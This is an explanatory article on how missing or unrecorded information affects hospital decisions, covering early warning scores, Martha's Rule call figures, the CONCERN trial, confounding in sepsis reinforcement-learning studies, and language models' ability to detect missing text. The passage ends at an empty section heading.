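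These gains depend on combining the two sources correctly. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, note that people routinely fail to benefit from a model's predictions even when these contain useful information. They show that decision-makers can guarantee an improvement when the model's errors are negatively correlated with their own, meaning that the model's estimate tends to be too high when theirs is too low, and vice versa.

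## Staff worry and recording patterns as signs of hidden illness

Once the outcomes are known, ExpertTest can show that doctors knew something the recorded inputs did not contain. On a hospital ward, that knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can act while the patient is getting worse. Hospitals can let anyone who is worried call for help, or train a model to infer worry from how staff use the record.

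### What an early warning score leaves out

An early warning score is a risk score, calculated from a patient's vital signs, that determines when staff should call for help. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) note in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that British hospitals must have a policy for escalating care based on such a score.

NEWS2, the standard version for adults in England, covers breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. Each measurement scores at most three points, with more points for values further from normal. A total of five triggers an urgent review, and seven triggers an emergency response. A score of three on any single measurement also triggers a review.

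Here is an invented patient who is alert, has a normal temperature and is breathing without extra oxygen.

| Measurement | Yesterday | Today | Points yesterday | Points today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 99% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse | 62 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The total is zero on both days. A nurse who looked after the patient on both days might well suspect bleeding, because every measurement has worsened. The score doesn't reflect this because it compares each new value with a fixed range, not with the patient's earlier values.

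Other signs never become measurements. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) mentions patients who grow paler as they need slightly more oxygen, whose blood pressure takes longer to recover after a nurse turns them, or whose mental state differs a little from usual. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* cites a systematic review of what makes nurses worry. The list includes agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, patients indicating that they feel unwell, and nurses being convinced that something is wrong without being able to say why.

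### Calling for help because of worry

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group with intensive-care skills that comes to the ward when a patient deteriorates. The criteria for calling the team often include worry, so a nurse can call even if the patient's score is normal. Rossetti and colleagues describe nurses' concern as a valid and frequent reason for these calls, but add that the evidence for escalating treatment on that basis had long counted only as expert opinion.

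Martha's Rule gives patients and their families in England the right to call as well. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after going into hospital with a pancreatic injury from a bicycle fall. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. In 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule* (2026).

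The rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks a concern is going unanswered can ask a different team for a review. Patients and families can ask for this review too.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives figures for the first 19 months, from September 2024.

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share of that caller's calls |
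|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff calls were the most likely to concern acute deterioration, but families made 65% of the deterioration calls because they called much more often. A hospital that accepted calls only from staff would have missed most of these cases. Many of the other calls were also useful, including 494 about problems or delays with medication and 392 about delayed investigations.

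From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the patient's last early warning score before the call would have triggered a review. In 1,816 (81%) of the 2,255 deterioration calls with such a score, it would not have triggered one. Of those patients, 14% then needed a transfer of care, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 55% needed another change in treatment.

NHS England concludes that the calls identify patients whose needs a score would not have revealed, which is probably true of many of them. But people use Martha's Rule when they think nobody is responding, and a patient with a high score has usually had a review already, so the calls are disproportionately about patients with normal scores. Some of those scores would also have risen later without a call. The 81% therefore does not mean that scores miss four in five deteriorating patients. The data also do not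 show how many patients deteriorated without anyone calling, or whether the changes in treatment improved outcomes, and NHS England advises caution in interpreting the figures.

The daily question to patients had some effect of its own. Staff had asked it in 78% of the deterioration cases reported since June 2025, and it prompted 448 calls. Of those calls, 80% led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

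The scheme is still growing. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total had passed 19,000 calls by July 2026, with a record 1,678 that month. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls in about six months and required no extra clinical staff. All emergency departments are due to adopt the rule by March 2028. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) reports that the government also extended it to maternity services in June 2026.

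### When a correct warning changes nothing

An accurate warning can fail to help patients. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) tested automated alerts on general medical wards. Of the patients with an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of those without one. But notifying a nurse of the risk did not change the share of alerted patients who went to intensive care or the share who died.

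*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested sending the alerts straight to a rapid response team instead. Among 571 patients on eight wards, 17.8% went to intensive care when the team received the alerts and 18.2% when the system hid them. With groups of roughly equal size, a trial this small could not rule out a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

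Studies without randomisation often report much better results. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service*, in which ward nurses could refer a patient on gut feeling, cites a review that found an 80% reduction in mortality with such services, but acknowledges that the underlying studies were of low quality. Bonnici and colleagues note that most earlier studies of electronic scores compared outcomes before and after a hospital introduced the system, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference.

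A warning achieves little if the recipient already knows about the danger or can do nothing further. A nurse who has watched a patient all day may learn little from an alert about that patient, but it could be much more useful to a doctor who has been elsewhere in the hospital.

### Informative missingness

Nurses and doctors also reveal what they suspect through the tests and checks they choose. If a doctor orders a clotting test at three in the morning, the order suggests that something is wrong, whatever the result. This is called informative missingness, which means that whether or when someone recorded a value gives information about the outcome.

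To use recording patterns, developers add a missingness indicator for each field, which is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is blank. They can also add the number of measurements in the past day, the time since the last one and the hour it was taken. The model then learns how both these patterns and the values relate to outcomes. Filling the blanks with averages and discarding the indicators would remove this information.

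The bleeding example shows how informative an indicator can be. Suppose doctors order an urgent clotting test for 80% of the patients who take blood thinners and for 10% of the others. The record shows the order but not yet the result. The tested group makes up 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24% of patients, and two thirds of them take blood thinners. Their risk is therefore 35%, compared with 7.4% for untested patients.

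If the model includes the indicator, the hospital can admit the tested patients and send the others home, for an expected loss of 0.66 per patient. Without the indicator, the hospital would admit everyone, for an expected loss of 0.86. The indicator reduces the expected loss by 0.20, half the reduction from knowing exactly who takes blood thinners, even though the model's inputs include neither the medication list nor a test result.

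The gain depends on the doctors' habits. The table shows what happens if those habits change after training while the patients stay the same.

| Who gets the test | What the hospital does | Loss with the indicator | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly patients on blood thinners, as in training | Admits 24% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Everyone, under a new protocol | Admits everyone | 0.86 | 0.86 |
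| Nobody, because the night laboratory has closed | Sends everyone home | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| A random 24%, for a research study | Admits that 24% | 1.16 | 0.86 |

In the last two rows, the hospital makes worse decisions with the indicator than without it. Closing the laboratory is the more harmful change, but it is easy to detect because tests disappear from the records. Random testing leaves no such trace in the inputs because it changes only the reason for ordering a test.

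A hospital can reduce this risk by recording why each test was ordered, such as a protocol, a research study or a clinician's own decision. The model can then learn only from the clinicians' decisions. Monitoring how often each department orders each test would reveal the more obvious changes.

### How CONCERN infers nurses' worry

The CONCERN early warning system applies this idea to nursing records. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, nurses concerned about a patient measure that patient differently. They may check more often than hospital policy requires, check at unusual times, or add a comment beside a reading.

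Colleagues rarely see these signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the thinking behind CONCERN, contrasts electronic records with paper charts, where a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records offered nothing that stood out in the same way. CONCERN looks for equivalent behaviour and shows the whole team the risk it estimates from it.

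Rossetti and colleagues built the model from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. It combines many decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Its inputs come from the previous 24 hours of nursing records and include when nurses checked the patient and what they decided about giving medication. The model also uses the time of day, the day of the week and how long the patient has been in hospital. This context matters because an extra check at 3 a.m. may mean more than an extra check during the morning round.

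The model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours and updates its estimate every hour. The estimate appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that staff see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt their work, but staff can open it to see what contributed to the prediction.

For training, deterioration meant the first cardiac arrest, rapid response call, sepsis, transfer to intensive care or death. Rapid response calls and transfers are themselves staff decisions, so the model partly learned to predict when staff would act. Such predictions are useful if they come early enough for staff to act sooner. In earlier work, the developers found that CONCERN predicted deterioration 42 hours sooner than other leading systems.

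### The CONCERN trial

The trial took place in four hospitals belonging to two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display the score and 37 to usual care. One health system took part from October 2020 to October 2021 and the other during the following year. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025.

The analysis covered 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate or intubate. Both groups had the same policies for responding to deterioration.

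The adjusted hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurred in the two groups, allowing for differences in age, other illnesses and several other factors. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with CONCERN.

| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
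| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84, not significant |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval about 22% to 47%). By NEJM Journal Watch's calculation, the absolute difference was 0.4 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that earlier transfers gave doctors time to treat patients before they became critically ill, which fits the lower death rate. A hospital with no spare intensive-care beds might not get the same benefit.

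Stays averaged 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days without it. Rossetti and colleagues report this as an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%.

The way the trial counted deaths makes the main result harder to interpret. In each group, the four events in the table and the patients discharged alive add up to the number of stays, so each stay counts only once. If a patient developed sepsis or went to intensive care and then died, the trial counted only the first event. The death percentages in the table are therefore lower than the overall death rates.

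This could favour CONCERN, because a death after an extra transfer to intensive care would not be counted. The adjusted ratios imply that the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than it otherwise would have. The extra transfers could explain the whole difference in deaths only if nearly all of those patients later died, which is unlikely. Comparing all deaths in hospital would settle the question more directly.

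The sepsis result also depends on staff behaviour. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff ordered a laboratory culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ trouble. If the icon changed how often doctors ordered cultures, the recorded rate of sepsis could change even if the true rate did not.

Randomising units instead of patients left the CONCERN group with patients who had slightly fewer other serious illnesses on average. Adjusting for this and other differences moved the hazard ratio for sepsis from 0.82 to 0.93 but barely changed the ratio for death. Patients also moved between units in different groups, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

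The comparison group had no risk icon, so the trial tested the whole system against usual care, not whether nursing patterns are a better basis for an icon than vital signs. The trial also ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, in two urban health systems, and Rossetti and colleagues warn that nursing practices elsewhere may differ. Such differences matter especially for a model that relies on recording habits. Even so, a large randomised trial that found a substantial difference in deaths is much stronger evidence than a retrospective study showing that nurses' records predict outcomes.

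### Entries that a model did not expect

CONCERN learns which recording patterns tend to precede deterioration. A more general approach is to train a model to predict the next entry in a patient's record and flag entries to which it gave a low probability. The usual measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is that probability. A routine blood count with a probability of 1 in 2 scores 1 bit, while an urgent clotting test at night with a probability of 1 in 500 scores about 9 bits.

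Surprise depends on what came before, so it can reveal changes that fixed ranges miss. A pulse of 90 scores 0 on NEWS2, but it may be very surprising in a patient whose pulse has been close to 62 for days.

A surprising entry can have several explanations. The patient's condition may have changed, or a doctor may have acted on something that is not in the record. Somebody may have typed the value incorrectly or entered it in the wrong patient's record. The entry may also be ordinary, but the model was trained on too few similar patients to predict it. The score is the same in all these cases, so someone has to check the value or ask the person who entered it.

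The same calculation works for absent entries. If 98% of similar patients have a medication list by the second day, its absence scores 5.6 bits. A system could then prompt staff to look for the list. But an unusual meal request may score higher than a missing drug allergy, so the system would still need to estimate whether the information could change the patient's treatment.

### Giving people a cheap way to signal

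A designer should give people at the bedside an easy way to signal what they know or suspect. The signal need not include an explanation, because nurses are sometimes right before they can say why.

Reviewing a patient because someone is worried can also be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. About 19% of Martha's Rule calls led to a transfer of care or a change in treatment for a deteriorating patient. Even if the other calls had no value, the reviews would be justified as long as each such change was worth more than about 5.4 times the cost of a review.

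Worry about a patient can either trigger a review directly or become another input to the model. Martha's Rule triggers a review directly, which works from the first day and prevents a reassuring score from overriding the caller's concern. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, describes a Dutch early warning score that took the second approach by including the nurse's overall impression of the patient. A model can learn how much weight to give worry, but only after enough cases with and without it have accumulated.

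Inferring worry from behaviour takes no extra effort from staff and can pick up concerns that nobody reports. However, it depends on staff having time to act on their concerns. A nurse with too many patients may skip the additional checks, and the estimated risk could fall just when the ward is least safe. CONCERN reduced deaths in a trial that ran while hospitals were short of staff, so this problem did not cancel its benefit there.

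The system can also influence its own inputs. If a red icon prompts a nurse to check a patient every hour, the model may count the extra checks as new evidence of concern and keep the icon red. Developers could exclude these checks if the system recorded which ones the icon prompted. A direct call for help avoids this problem because the caller states the concern, so hospitals that infer worry from records should also keep the phone line.

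## Treatment data in which the reasons for treatment were not recorded

Staff treat a patient differently when they are worried about them, and the record often includes the treatment but not the worry. A model trained on such records can still be right on average if it only predicts what will happen under current care, but if it learns which treatment to recommend, it can be wrong for every patient.

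Suppose a hospital has many infected patients with identical records. Half of them look very ill, but nobody records this. A drug lowers the risk of death for all of them, and doctors give it mostly to those who look very ill.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Risk of death without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look very ill (half) | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Do not look very ill (half) | 20% | 5% | 10% |
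| All, as the record shows them | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Four in five of the treated patients looked very ill, so their death rate is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.33. For untreated patients it is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20. A model that compares these two rates will recommend withholding the drug. If the hospital then withholds it from everyone, the overall death rate will rise from 26.5% to 35%, whereas giving everyone the drug would lower it to 22.5%.

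This is hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. The 33% is well calibrated as long as doctors keep choosing patients the same way. But the recommendation changes who gets the drug, so the recorded averages no longer apply.

The drug is the better choice however the patient looks, so the missing fact is not decision-relevant for a new patient. But without that fact, the model cannot learn from past patients that the drug works.

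### What programs learned from sepsis records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if these are not enough, vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still disputed. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a system intended to find better doses from past cases.

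The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. It learned offline, from records alone, so it could not try a treatment and see what happened. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the records covered 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from Boston. The system divided each stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested doses of fluid and vasopressor.

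*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. The system recommended vasopressors 30% of the time for test patients, compared with 17% for their doctors.

Other programs that learned from the same database tended to recommend less treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) used 21,189 stays and found a bias against high doses of both fluids and vasopressors. As in the drug example, the bias arose because sicker and healthier patients were grouped into the same state. The healthier ones receive less treatment and die less often, so the program chooses less treatment for everyone in that state.

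Some of the missing information was in the record but was lost when patients' data were grouped into states. Liu and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes when forming the states. Patients with and without septic shock who still shared a state had received more similar vasopressor doses than before, which suggests that the new states captured more of the information the doctors had used. This method cannot recover information that was never recorded.

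Even with the new states, the program rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. That confidence came from retraining the program on resampled sets of patients, a method that cannot detect bias in the data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The program also estimated that the doctors' treatment was not significantly better than giving every patient no vasopressors and minimal fluid. This is hard to believe for patients in septic shock, and confounding would produce such an estimate.

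### When a bad policy gets a good evaluation

Researchers cannot safely try an unproven treatment policy on patients, so they estimate its results from patients whom doctors treated in other ways. One method gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the new policy. In the drug example, this method would give a death rate of 20% for a policy of withholding the drug, when the true rate is 35%.

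Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built a simple sepsis simulator in which they could check such estimates. The simulated doctor had access to each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, glucose level and diabetes status, and usually chose the best treatment. They then trained a program on 1,000 of these simulated cases with glucose level and diabetes status hidden.

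Three evaluation methods predicted that the program's policy would do well, but it did poorly in the simulator. Riachi and colleagues describe one patient whose glucose was dangerously low but whose other signs were normal. The program recommended stopping treatment and predicted a good chance of recovery.

When the program was given every variable, including the two that had been hidden, the weighting method's median estimate was closer to the truth, but a method that relied on a learned model of the patients was still too optimistic. With only 1,000 cases, many combinations of state and treatment were rare or absent.

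Another common check is to show that patients died less often when their doctors' doses were close to the program's. Riachi and colleagues point out that a program that never recommends treatment can produce a similar pattern, because the sickest patients receive the highest doses.

### Two worlds that fit the same records

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) uses a pair of possible worlds to show why the data are not enough to answer such questions. The same approach works for the drug example. In World 1, patients with this record are all alike, their doctors effectively choose at random who gets the drug, and the drug is harmful. World 2 is the situation described earlier.

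| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden difference between patients | None | Half look very ill |
| Recorded death rate with the drug | 33% | 33% |
| Recorded death rate without it | 20% | 20% |
| Death rate if everyone received the drug | 33% | 22.5% |
| Death rate if nobody did | 20% | 35% |
| Best action | Withhold the drug | Give the drug |

A million more records of the same kind would fit both worlds equally well, so they could not show which one is real.

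Pace and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty delphic and add it to the usual aleatoric and epistemic terms. They define it as the variance in an action's estimated value across all the worlds compatible with the data. If the two worlds are equally plausible, the estimated risk from withholding the drug is 7.5 percentage points above average in one and 7.5 below in the other, so the delphic variance is 0.075² ≈ 0.0056. For giving the drug, the variance is 0.0525² ≈ 0.0028.

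With unlimited data, the epistemic term falls to zero but the delphic term stays the same. The best action depends entirely on which world is real, yet the delphic term can be easy to overlook. For withholding the drug, it makes up only about 3% of the total variance, and the rest is the ordinary variation between patients who live and patients who die.

### Estimating and penalising the disagreement

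Nobody can list every compatible world, so Pace and colleagues train a small set of latent-variable models, which include an unrecorded variable. Each model learns to infer this variable from a patient's whole stay, and learns how it affected the doctor's choices and the results. The models differ in how many dimensions the hidden variable has and how widely they assume its values vary. They all estimate the value of the same new policy, and the variance between their estimates is the delphic uncertainty.

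The learning program then lowers the value of actions on which the models disagree:

penalised value = estimated value − λ × delphic variance

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the drug example, the recorded survival rate is 80% without the drug and 67% with it. Withholding the drug has the larger delphic variance, so setting λ above about 45 would switch the recommendation to giving it. That would be correct in World 2 but harmful in World 1. The penalty depends on how much the worlds disagree about each action and provides no evidence about which world is real.

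Pace and colleagues tested the method on a version of Oberst and Sontag's simulator that hid only diabetes. The delphic estimate did not shrink with more data, and it grew when the simulated doctor relied more on diabetes. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

They also used records of more than 33,000 admissions to an intensive-care unit in Bern. To create known gaps, they hid up to 14 recorded variables, such as age and diagnoses, during training, then used them to evaluate the policies. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

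| Data | Copying the doctors | Standard offline learning | With the delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, diabetes hidden | 38.5 | 31.1 | 54.9 |
| Hospital, all 14 variables hidden | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Hospital, neurological diagnosis hidden | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Hospital, no variables hidden | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The simulator result is the more convincing of the two because the simulator gives the true outcome of each policy. The result comes from a test with strong confounding, in which diabetes could change the probability of a treatment by a factor of up to 46. A program that learned by trial and error in the simulator scored 67.8. How the penalty was applied also mattered, since excluding every action above an uncertainty limit scored only 24.6, worse than making no correction.

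The hospital scores are estimated from records, so they cannot account for anything the Bern staff never recorded. Six clinicians also compared the programs' choices without knowing their source. They tended to prefer the penalised policy to copying the doctors when much information was missing, but preferred copying when more was available.

The penalised policy differed most from the doctors' decisions when patients were severely ill, giving them less fluid and fewer vasopressors. Pace and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable when the effects of a treatment are uncertain, and one clinician said they would also be more conservative if they lacked information. But withholding treatment from a patient in shock is not necessarily cautious, and confounding already biases the estimates in favour of withholding it.

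### Whether a handful of models is enough

Pace and colleagues used 10 models for the simulator and 15 for the hospital records because adding more, up to 20, barely changed the average uncertainty. This shows that further models of the same design would give similar results, but not that the models cover the range of possible worlds.

In the drug example, nothing in the data would make any model more likely to resemble World 2. Training also discourages storing unnecessary information in the hidden variable, and World 1 needs no hidden variable. If nine models out of ten resembled World 1, the delphic variance of withholding the drug would fall from 0.0056 to 0.0020. If all ten did, the variance would be zero, and the program would recommend withholding the drug and give no warning.

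A hidden condition is a little easier to detect in real stays, because one that persists can leave traces across many decisions. Even so, a high delphic uncertainty estimate is stronger evidence of a problem than a low one is of safety. Pace and colleagues say the best way to approximate the set of compatible worlds is still an open question.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis replaces the sample of worlds with an explicit limit on how strong the hidden factor can be. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes the general form, in which the analyst considers every process that would produce the observed data without exceeding the limit, then reports the lowest and highest values of the effect in question.

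The classic limit, Γ (gamma), applies to the odds of treatment. If Γ is 2, the hidden factor can make one patient's odds of receiving the drug at most twice those of another patient with the same record. For an outcome such as death, this means the odds of dying if given the drug can differ by at most a factor of 2 between patients who received it and patients with the same record who did not.

In the drug example, the treated patients' odds of death are 0.33 / 0.67 = 0.49. With a Γ of 2, the untreated patients' odds, had they received the drug, would be between 0.25 and 0.99, or a risk of 20% to 50%. Half of the patients received the drug, so the death rate if everyone had received it would be the average of this risk and 33%, or 26% to 41%. The same steps give the range for withholding the drug.

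| Γ | Death rate if everyone received the drug | Death rate if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 33% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 29% to 38% | 17% to 24% |
| 2 | 26% to 41% | 16% to 27% |
| 4 | 22% to 50% | 13% to 35% |
| 16 | 18% to 61% | 11% to 50% |

The ranges first meet at a Γ of 1.97. Beyond that point the recommendation could flip, because giving the drug is the better choice in some worlds within the limit. The overlap means that the records cannot rule out that the drug works, but it does not show that it does. In World 2 the odds of treatment are 4 for patients who look very ill and 1/4 for the others, so the true Γ is 16. A Γ of 2 would be enough to undermine the recommendation, and a doctor's impression of a patient could easily double the odds of treatment.

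The bounds can be wider than necessary. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) notes that the classic method limits how the hidden factor affects treatment but does not model its relationship with the outcomes. The analyst therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which the factor is as closely related to death as the data permit.

### Sepsis and repeated decisions

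Intensive-care patients receive many treatment decisions, and a small bias in each one can compound. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect and a hidden trait, present in half of the patients, guarantees a good outcome. The trait also raises the odds of treatment at every decision by a factor of Γ. Among patients treated every time over T decisions, those with the trait outnumber those without it by Γ^(T/2) to 1. If Γ is 2 and decisions are made every four hours for three days (T = 18), the ratio is 512 to 1, so constant treatment appears almost perfect.

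They get useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. In simulated sepsis data with a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that starting antibiotics was better than not starting them until the assumed Γ reached 5.6. A simpler bound showed this only up to 1.75. The method works only if later decisions follow from what staff recorded.

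Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, allow for confounding at every decision and apply their method to real sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They use a related limit, Λ (lambda), on how far a patient's odds of treatment given the hidden factor can differ from the odds given the record alone. The recommendation in the drug example could flip at Λ = 1.65.

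*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the choice of Λ as a matter of policymakers' prior beliefs. Bruns-Smith and Zhou base the choice partly on data. They leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the predicted odds of treatment change. The odds changed by a factor of at most 1.42 in 90% of cases and at most 2.48 in 99%. An analyst could then argue that no unrecorded variable is likely to matter more than the strongest recorded ones. That argument is weaker for a doctor's overall impression, which may matter more than any single laboratory value.

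As the assumed Λ rose, the recommendations shifted from fluids alone towards vasopressors. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that this agrees with clinical concerns about excessive fluids, but do not present it as medical advice. Pace and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, reduced vasopressor use in severely ill patients. The studies used different hospitals and rewards, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they show that protecting against hidden confounding does not always mean recommending less treatment.

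Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method also assumes that the hidden factor does not persist from one decision to the next, except through what the record shows. This rules out lasting factors such as a patient's medical history or social circumstances. Their test checks whether earlier entries in the record improve predictions of the patient's next state. If the test shows that the assumption fails because of lasting factors, they advise investing in better measurement or using a model with a hidden state.

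### Recording the reason

Even an imperfect recorded sign of the hidden factor can help. In simulated pricing and advertising decisions, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adjusting for such signs improved the learned policy, and by more when confounding was stronger. The treatments themselves also have to be recorded. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) analysed 500 sepsis stays with a method that accounts for unrecorded treatments, and found that accounting for them may change the estimated value of a policy for giving fluids.

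In the drug example, the hospital could ask doctors to record whether each patient looks very ill. Among patients who look very ill, 40% die with the drug and 60% without it. If appearance is the only hidden factor, notes on about 800 patients would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

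## Whether language models notice that information is missing

Unlike a fixed risk score, a language model can read free text, such as a doctor's note that a patient looks very ill. It may also be better able to notice when information is missing, because it has learned from many other texts what a description of a bleeding patient usually contains. For example, it could point out that a patient's description has no medication list.

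A useful model has to notice the missing information, judge whether it could change the answer, and act on that judgment by abstaining or asking. Suppose a doctor asks whether a bleeding patient can go home. Three models might all wrongly advise discharge, each for a different reason that needs a different remedy. One might never notice that the medication list is missing. Another might notice but assume that the patient takes no medication. A third might reason that blood thinners would change the answer but recommend discharge anyway.

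### Spotting a deleted line

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of noticing by giving a model a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, then asking it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. A short program that compares the two versions would find every missing line.

The table shows results for six of the 14 models. The F1 score combines the share of deleted lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that had been deleted. A perfect list scores 100.

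| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Models were much better at detecting added text than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the documents, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes.

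They suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word in its input to the others, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with the placeholder "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The mean relative gain was 41.9%. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

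The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader. Either way, software that prepares a record for a language model should write "medication list: not recorded" instead of leaving out the heading.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may score much higher. Even a perfect score would show little about whether a model notices what is missing from medical records, because nobody has a complete copy of a patient's record to compare with the incomplete one.

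### Deciding whether a text is sufficient

A model that lacks a complete copy of the text has to compare what it was given with what the question requires. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that search for documents and pass them to a language model. They call the documents sufficient if they support a definitive, plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

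A model can apply this definition without knowing the right answer. Given one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases.

Leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient, so a system that answered only when the classifier found the documents sufficient would discard many good answers. Joren and colleagues instead use a small additional model, which uses the classifier's result and the main model's confidence to decide whether the system should answer. Developers can adjust how many questions the system answers. With this method, the share of answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

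A model's confidence helps here because the model may have learned the answer in training. But it cannot have learned in training whether a particular patient takes blood thinners, so a medical system should give more weight to whether the patient's record contains enough information.

The AA-Omniscience test from the firm Artificial Analysis measures a different failure, in which a model guesses at facts it never learned. The test's questions are complete and have known answers, which more training or a web search could supply. A model could do well on this test and still assume that a patient with no medication list takes no medication.

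### Judging whether the missing fact could matter

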